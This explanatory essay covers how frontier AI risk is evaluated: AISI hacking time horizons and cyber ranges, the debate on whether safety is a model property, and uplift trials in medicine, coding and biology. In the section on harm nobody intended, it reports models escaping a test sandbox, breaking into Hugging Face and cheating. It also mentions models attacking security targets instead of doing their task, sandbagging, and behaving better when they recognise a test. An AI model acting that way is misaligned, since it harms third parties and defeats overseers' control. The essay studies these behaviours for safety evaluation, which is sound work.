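The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same pattern with its own private questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in 2024 and later exceeded their score by up to 60%.

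### The length of a hacking task

For hacking, AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI would expect it to succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the ones in the test.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. The newer estimate describes progress since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of period.

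AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new trend.

Other estimates are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

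AISI's trend is fairly robust for the tasks in its test. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these six could not show how far its abilities went beyond them. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). This kept results comparable between models but understated what the newest ones could do. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

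AISI therefore relies increasingly on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both ranges simulate small networks without active defences, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside.

The latest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

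Some of the conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the public version's safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still took the result seriously. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

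That reaction seems right, because a cyber range test is much closer to the harm than a virology exam, which leaves nearly all the physical work undone. Taking over a simulated network differs from a real attack mostly in the defenders, the safeguards and the details of the target. The user's skill also matters much less when the model carries out the steps itself.

### Is safety a property of the model?

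The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) objected to the emphasis on models before most of these results existed. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their essay is mainly about misuse.

A phishing email is meant to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the malicious part is the webpage or file, which the model writing the email isn't shown. To avoid ever writing a phishing email, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work no matter who wrote the message.

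They argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the difficult parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. A model could help with some of this, they said, but most of the questions would be about general biology, so blocking all such help would mean refusing to help with any bioengineering.

A hypothetical model that never writes anything false could still be used for disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

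They allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material or memorised copyrighted text. They first counted non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew this after a reader objected that a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. Developers can still make models refuse all nude images, which restricts legitimate users far less than refusing to write any emails would.

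Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Open-weight models support this reply, because the only safeguards a developer can give a private copy are those built into the model.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. O'Keefe's point is about where to intervene, and it could be correct even if test scores predicted harm poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor still support testing. They want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating an attack from gathering information to hiding the traces. AISI's cyber ranges come close to what they asked for. Shevlane and colleagues had also called model evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and recommended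 testing models both with and without tools and filters.

Researchers still disagree about how much evidence of a user's purpose is available to a model or the safeguards around it. The argument that a model lacks the context to judge is weaker for agents. A chatbot that writes one email has little evidence of fraud, but an agent that also builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has plenty. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several conversations or accounts. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra therefore look across conversations and apply stricter limits to accounts that seem risky. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that judging an account by its whole history would be easier than judging each request.

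The biology example holds up less well today. Models now give expert-level advice on some of the laboratory problems that the essay lists as the difficult parts, though they still can't supply materials or manual skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a judgement from earlier joint work that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. After Astra's results, applying that judgement to today's models would require new evidence.

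Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives still holds. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous answers, it can train the model to refuse. But if it builds the best possible hacking system around the model and the system works, it may have found a danger that it can't fix, and it would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They conclude that outsiders should lead such tests, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

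### What a failed test can rule out

Testing the model alone has practical advantages, whether or not safety is a property of the model. Model tests are cheap compared with a trial involving hundreds of people, and evaluators can easily repeat them. AISI normally ran each task in its trends report ten times per model. Developers can also run the tests early, while they can still change their plans. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing smaller models before a big training run, then testing the new model at intervals during training.

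A poor result can also be reassuring. If specialists with good tools can't get a model to solve a problem, a novice probably can't either. On this argument, a model's ability limits how much it can help its users. OpenAI relied on this reasoning until 2025, when it explained that its models had not been capable enough to pose severe risks even without safeguards.

But OpenAI's own policy calls any single attempt at elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the real world. The two ideas are compatible:

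help available to users ≤ what the model can do

test score ≤ what the model can do

A low test score is reassuring only if the testers drew out nearly all of the model's ability, and they have often failed to. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. According to AISI, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised success on a well-known software test by almost 40% compared with the best models with minimal scaffolding. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had found no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously.

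A person and a model can succeed together where each would fail alone. Suppose a model suggests three explanations for a failed experiment but can't tell which is right, while a technician could test all three but would never have thought of them. Together they could find the right explanation, but the model would fail if tested alone. Shevlane and colleagues noted that the user, hired helpers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing skill.

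The upper bound also concerns how difficult a task the model can do, and some harms don't require difficult tasks. A model that writes ordinary friendly messages would raise no concern in a test of dangerous capabilities, but it might let one swindler run a thousand romance scams at once. For harms like this, price and speed matter more than whether the model can do something that experts find hard.

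The argument therefore works best when the task is demanding, the test is recent and the model fails by a wide margin. New models quickly narrow that margin. If the best hacking models had a time horizon one quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings would close the gap. That would take 16 months at AISI's November 2025 rate, and a little over nine months at the February 2026 rate. The argument no longer offers reassurance about Astra's hacking ability.

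### When nobody is using the model

Asking what a system lets people do misses harm that no person intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the case as an example of dangerous capability and misalignment occurring together. The break-in depended on the opportunities open to the AI itself, in this case a route out of the test environment, rather than on any ability a criminal gained.

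OpenAI later built a test around this incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The test measures what a model tends to do rather than how skilled it is. A perfect score is hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, a problem Shevlane and colleagues warned about in 2023.

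The upper-bound argument also applies when the AI itself is the actor. A model that can't carry out a harmful task by itself won't cause the harm alone even if it is misaligned, and OpenAI's policy lists this among the possible grounds for confidence in a model. Capability tests are therefore worth keeping even for someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about misuse, because an evaluator would learn little from a trial with human users about what a model does when nobody has asked for harm.

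This reassurance weakens as models improve. On hacking, OpenAI has to rely on Astra's alignment and on monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. Good evidence about alignment is hard to get. Shevlane and colleagues expected thorough alignment tests to be the hardest kind to build, because a model has to behave well across a very wide range of situations.

### What evaluators should report

By 2026 the criticism of model tests had become more specific. Carter Musheno, who wrote the CSIS analysis, objects to presenting scores as complete measures of real-world risk. Musheno argues that an impressive skill is dangerous only if it weakens something that stops a particular actor from causing a particular harm. Musheno compares the actor's resources and expertise to a ladder that AI can add rungs to. A state laboratory may need one more rung, while a novice with the same model needs a dozen,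 including some, such as uranium, that no model can supply.

Musheno proposes that evaluations cover six items. The table applies them to the virology exam and to AISI's Zero Energy range.

| Item | Virology Capabilities Test, o3 | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome and threshold | No specific harm; the test measures practical knowledge | Takeover of a simulated company network |
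| Actor, and what the actor already has | No actor; experts serve only as a comparison | No human attacker; the model works alone |
| Bottleneck that the model weakens | Access to expert troubleshooting advice | Skilled labour in planning and carrying out an attack |
| Change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise needed | Better answers than most experts; effect on users unknown | 12 successes in 12 runs, the fastest in just over five hours; concealment untested, with nobody watching |
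| Human work and physical limits that remain | Materials, equipment and hands-on skill | Getting past safeguards and active defenders |
| Possible help to defenders | Legitimate laboratories can use the same advice | Companies can look for their own weaknesses first |

Evaluators can fill in much of this without recruiting anyone, including whether safeguards were on, which steps a human performed and what the simulation left out. The second and fourth items are harder, particularly in biology, because they require knowing what certain people could do before they had the model and what they can do with it. Musheno recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without the model.

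Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They write that methods for doing so are still immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the other systems it works with. Without a description of the misuse, an evaluator can't know whether a test covers the step that matters.

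## How a trial with human users works

In an *uplift trial*, researchers give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. The design comes from medicine, where doctors test a new drug by giving it to a randomly chosen group of patients.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a free chatbot helps passengers claim compensation for a cancelled flight. They recruit 200 adults who have never made such a claim, because they would learn little about ordinary passengers by testing travel lawyers. A computer randomly assigns half of them to use the chatbot and half to a baseline, which is the internet without AI. If people chose their own group, the chatbot group might attract more confident computer users, and researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the people caused a difference in results.

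The researchers fix the task and the criteria for success before anyone starts. Every participant gets the same invented booking and one hour to write a claim. A claim succeeds if it cites the right rule and asks for the right amount. Ideally, the researchers register this plan publicly beforehand (*preregistration*), so that they can't choose a measure afterwards that makes the results look better. Graders mark the claims without knowing which group each one came from. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect AI to help them may try harder.

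Researchers normally compare participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if someone in the chatbot group never opened the chatbot. Dropping such people would leave only the keen users in that group and undo the benefit of randomising. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering people AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it well.

### Two ways to measure uplift

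Researchers can report uplift as the *difference* between two success rates or as their *ratio*. The two can give very different impressions, as in this invented example:

| Task | Success with the baseline | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 of 100 people | 6 of 100 people | 4 percentage points | 3 |
| Easier | 50 of 100 people | 70 of 100 people | 20 percentage points | 1.4 |

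AI tripled the success rate on the hard task, although 94 of 100 people still failed. If 1,000 people attempted each task, AI would add 40 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. The difference in success rates is therefore the better measure for an assessor who knows roughly how many people will try. The ratio of the rates is useful to an assessor who instead knows how often something already happens. For example, if criminals succeed at a certain fraud five times a year, and AI triples their success rate without changing the number of attempts, the assessor would expect about 15 successful frauds a year.

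When few people succeed without AI, a small change in their number can change the ratio a lot. In the hard task, one more success in the baseline group would cut the ratio from 3 to 2. If nobody in that group succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated.

Medical trials often also report an *odds ratio*, which compares the two groups' odds (successes divided by failures) and is easy to misread. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed patients' cases, and half of the students used a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Students with the LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The difference is 45 points and the ratio is 2.4, but the odds ratio is 7.0. Reading the odds ratio as "seven times as many correct diagnoses" greatly overstates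 the uplift. On one case, 85.3% of the LLM group and none of the control group got the diagnosis right, so the ratio can't be calculated even though the uplift was 85.3 points.

### The gap between a model and its users

Neither measure of uplift includes the model's own score. Comparing that score with what users achieve gives another quantity, which is the most useful one for deciding how far to trust tests of the model alone:

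uplift = success of people with the model − success of people with the baseline

gap = success of the model alone − success of people with the model

If a model succeeds 90% of the time alone, its users 60% and the baseline group 30%, then the uplift (users minus baseline) and the gap (model alone minus users) are both 30 points. The AI helps its users a great deal, but they get only part of the benefit it could provide. The gap is negative when users do better than the model alone, which can happen if they correct its mistakes or supply something it lacks.

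The best-known measurement of this gap comes from a trial of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they thought relevant.

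Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

A computer assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

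| | Models alone | People with a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Better than people with a model |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people with a model |

For naming relevant conditions, the gap was at least 60 points and the uplift was negative. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people using AI, who succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, so the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. For choosing a course of action, the gap was only about 12 points, largely because the models themselves weren't very good at this.

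The 60-point gap may be somewhat inflated. An answer needed only one correct condition, so listing more conditions gave more chances to be right. Participants listed 1.33 on average, and a model answering alone might well have listed more. The choice among five courses of action doesn't have this problem. The main finding is that the three models didn't help people find the right answers, even though they could give those answers when tested alone. This would hold even if the gap were much smaller, because it rests on the comparison with the control group.

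### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could see where the information got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. The rate of identifying a relevant condition therefore fell by roughly 26 points before the model gave its answer, and by at least another 34 between the model's answer and the user's.

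The earlier loss came partly from what users left out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that contained only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Even small omissions could matter a lot. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised the one who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

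*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that ordinary medical tests of LLMs skip this stage because they start from a tidy case instead of a patient's rambling account. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is also why doctors learn to take a history.

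The later loss is harder to blame on users. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A correct suggestion does little to help a user who can't tell it from the wrong ones. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

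A developer could reduce both losses without teaching the model any more medicine, by making it ask better questions and rank its suggestions more clearly. Users might then succeed much more often even if the model's exam score stayed the same. That would help patients, but similar changes could also help people carry out a dangerous task, so a trial showing little uplift for such a task may become outdated as soon as someone improves the product.

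Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict the trial's results. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the related questions, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related to real users' scores, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated. They were also unnaturally consistent, since in most combinations of model and scenario all ten simulated patients made the right choice or all ten made the wrong one.

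The trial has limits besides its scoring. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining an illness, and someone who was really in pain might describe it better or take the answer more seriously. The scenarios covered fairly common conditions, for which a search engine works well.

The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, before reasoning models were widely available. They wrote that it was unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. No one appears to have published a direct repeat with current models. A much larger trial with 6,360 participants, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public. According to Veeva, a clinical-trials site, it compares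 people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine and with DeepSeek alone, so it could measure both the uplift and the gap. The trial by Bean and colleagues is strong evidence that a large gap can exist, but until newer results appear, it remains weak evidence of how large the gap is for people using a 2026 chatbot.

### Trials in which AI clearly helped

Other trials have found substantial uplift. AISI's *AI and the future of work* reports a pilot in which 500 people did office-style tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. Everyone got a short tutorial, and a randomly chosen group also got access to a leading model from early 2025. People with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute.

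If quality rose by 25% and points per minute by 61%, people with AI must have taken roughly 22% less time on average. AISI did not find a statistically significant difference in time, because the times varied too much for a trial of this size to rule out chance.

The benefits also differed by task. AI improved quality by 22% on a monitoring task and by 23% on a technical drafting task, without making people significantly faster. On a task about interpreting information for others, it cut the time by 42% without significantly improving quality. Organising and planning work was the only task with no significant gain. AISI suggests, plausibly, that models are weaker at such open-ended work. Noisy grading may also have hidden a real effect, since AISI's automated graders agreed least with human graders on this task.

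AISI's participants had the material for each task in front of them, and three of the four tasks had fairly definite answers. That probably made the help easier to use than in the medical trial, where people had to decide which details of a story to pass on. The rheumatology students had the advantage of knowing enough medicine to describe a case properly and recognise a sensible diagnosis.

Even experts can have trouble judging a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly without help and 82.6% with an LLM. When the model gave a source that a physician considered supportive, physicians who were initially wrong accepted its correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But those who were initially right resisted its incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Citations made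 physicians more likely to trust the model whether it was right or wrong, which helped overall because it was usually right.

Users can also benefit by handing over the whole job. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, asked five people with data science degrees to recompute published results from the original code and data. Each person did five papers by hand and five with a coding agent running GPT-5.4. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did.

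In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the person only had to start it. When the user does almost nothing, the model's performance with a user can differ little from its performance alone. The trial was tiny, though, and its participants had all helped write the paper. It also measured time, not whether the answers were correct.

### Why trial results are hard to interpret

Randomisation solves the problem of comparing unlike groups, but AI creates other problems for trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials, or were running them, about what had gone wrong. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 trials, seven of them about misuse. The median trial had 110 participants.

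A company can update a chatbot halfway through a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee noticed a model refusing more requests than it had when the team was designing the experiment, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all users at once, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions. If it reaches only some users, people in the same group are using different versions. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a trial.

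Baselines also change. Programmers had code-completion software long before chatbots, and search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. Nadgir and colleagues had to forbid these summaries in their manual sessions. An "internet without AI" group is therefore increasingly artificial. It is still the right comparison for measuring what AI as a whole has added, but a developer that wants to know how much risk one new model adds also needs a group with the models people already use. A trial could include both groups, but it would have to recruit more people.

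People in the control group may also use AI despite being told not to. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, while patients can't easily buy an experimental drug. Suppose the true success rate is 60% with AI and 30% without it, and a third of the control group cheats. The control group's success rate rises to 40%, and the measured uplift falls from 30 percentage points to 20. Researchers can lend participants laptops that block AI websites, keep the groups apart, or let participants admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Rewarding success makes a trial more realistic but gives the control group more reason to cheat.

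Users differ in their skill with AI, and they improve with practice. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to show little uplift but thought the same beginner might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone first, or balance the groups by experience, but they still have to decide whose skill they want to measure. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do if a company released the model and they had several years to learn. A trial with untrained volunteers measures how well users do today, but decisions about releasing a model, especially an open-weight one that nobody can withdraw, depend more on how well users would do after those years of learning.

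Researchers running misuse trials can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. They also have to choose one route to the harm, and a trial that finds no uplift on that route can't rule out uplift on another. The person running a hacking trial said that uplift on a task doesn't matter if the task isn't realistic.

Of these problems, leaks and inexperienced users tend to make uplift look smaller than it will be in practice, while tasks that suit AI unusually well and graders impressed by fluent writing can make it look larger. In the misuse trials, underestimating uplift seems the greater danger, because a determined criminal can practise for months and choose among many models.

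### When programmers won't work without AI

Paskov and colleagues note that the name "uplift study" is misleading, since some trials find no improvement. They cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

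This mistake is a good reason to run trials instead of asking people whether AI helps them. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on familiar code, who had the least to gain.

When METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to join if they might have to do half their tasks without AI. Some who did join held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. In early 2026, METR concluded that the new data probably understated how much AI speeds programmers up, and announced that it would change the trial's design.

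An invented example shows how much leaving out tasks can distort a trial's result. A programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a reduction of 25%. Now suppose the programmer leaves four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. The remaining six tasks take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, a reduction of only 8%. Even perfect randomisation of these six tasks would not correct the result, because the other four were left out beforehand.

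Researchers can avoid this by setting the tasks themselves, as Nadgir and colleagues did, though those tasks may be less like people's real work. Paskov and colleagues report another option from one of their interviewees. Companies often release a product to some customers before others. If the order is unrelated to the customers' ability, researchers can compare those who have the product with those still waiting, and nobody has to give up a tool they already depend on. This method works for measuring productivity but would be a poor way to find out whether a model helps people make weapons.

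### Stricter trials and faster ones

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, May 2026) turns many of these concerns into 33 guidelines. Under the guidelines, researchers should fix the model version, check whether participants follow the rules, and define in advance which people and settings the result applies to. If participants are likely to share tips, researchers should randomise whole classes or teams instead of individuals. The guidelines also set out four increasing levels of openness: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the data, having an outsider verify the work, and testing whether the result holds up when others repeat the study.

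Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if AI had no effect. For new claims about cause and effect, Kelly and colleagues recommend lowering this threshold to 0.5%. The stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely, which makes sense for a company advertising its product. But unless the trial is much larger, it also makes a real effect easier to miss, and missing a real effect on weapons-making could be far worse than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues also recommend reporting the estimated size of the effect with its range of uncertainty, which is more useful for assessing safety. If the estimated uplift is 5 points but the range includes 20, a safety assessor should plan for the possibility of 20.

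Stricter trials take more time than developers usually have. METR published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology for eight weeks. The trial found no significant uplift from AI on the core tasks taken together, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run a trial like this for every model.

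METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quick tests of the model alone in between. The trials would show how test scores relate to what users achieve, so developers could use the results to interpret newer models' scores. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that this relationship stays fairly stable for six months. It also works only for releases that a company can restrict later, which excludes open-weight models.

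The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimate of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Staff time was the greater constraint, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) also found a cultural obstacle when they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Most valued studies with people, but technical researchers tended to value them less. Lack of time, money and access to participants held many back.

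METR's post also warns that a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill together. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined a photograph of a failed experiment. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure to grade them against.

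Safeguards also take months to build. METR's post therefore advises companies to develop and test them before a trial shows they are needed. A company that waited for the result would have to delay its next model or leave the current one on sale without adequate protection.

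## Trials in biology

Researchers first looked for uplift in biology by asking people to write plans. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students with some training in the subject. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Graders scored the accuracy of their answers to questions about creating a biological threat on a 10-point scale. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance.

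RAND, an American research institute, published a similar study that year. Its 36 participants, who included experts, students and novices, wrote plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had the public version of one of two models, which sometimes refused to help. Compared with the internet-only group, people with one model scored slightly lower and people with the other scored slightly higher.

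The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that controlled studies of this kind found limited evidence that AI added much to what people could already do with the internet. But these two studies used models from 2023, and neither asked participants to do laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and METR drew its lessons from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. A computer then assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

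The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met criteria set in advance.

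There were five tasks. Three of them made up a "core sequence", which stands in for the work of creating a virus from its known genetic code. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that can't reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues give more exact figures for some of them:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
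|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered before the trial began. It corresponds to four people with AI and five without.

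The AI group did best at growing cells. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. This comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

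Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

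People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has normally passed the earlier ones. Progress still matters because someone who gets stuck near the end after eight weeks might finish with another month.

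Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. These findings don't measure uplift directly, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's trial did. But the findings suggest that the novices had difficulty getting what they needed from the models.

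### What the trial could have detected

A trial may find no significant difference because what it tested doesn't work, or because the trial was too small to detect the effect. Researchers can distinguish the two by calculating how large an effect the trial would probably have detected.

Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the control group, and that the true rate with AI is 20%. The difference between two groups of 76 people would still vary by chance from one trial to the next. The usual measure of this variation, the standard error, is:

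√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points

In a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, a result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors, or about 8.9 points. If the true difference were exactly 8.9 points, the result would be significant only half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the usual standard for a reliable trial, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 4.5 points. The total is 13.4 points, an increase from 6.6% to 20%.

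The trial could therefore reliably detect AI tripling novices' success rate, but not doubling it. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17.5%.

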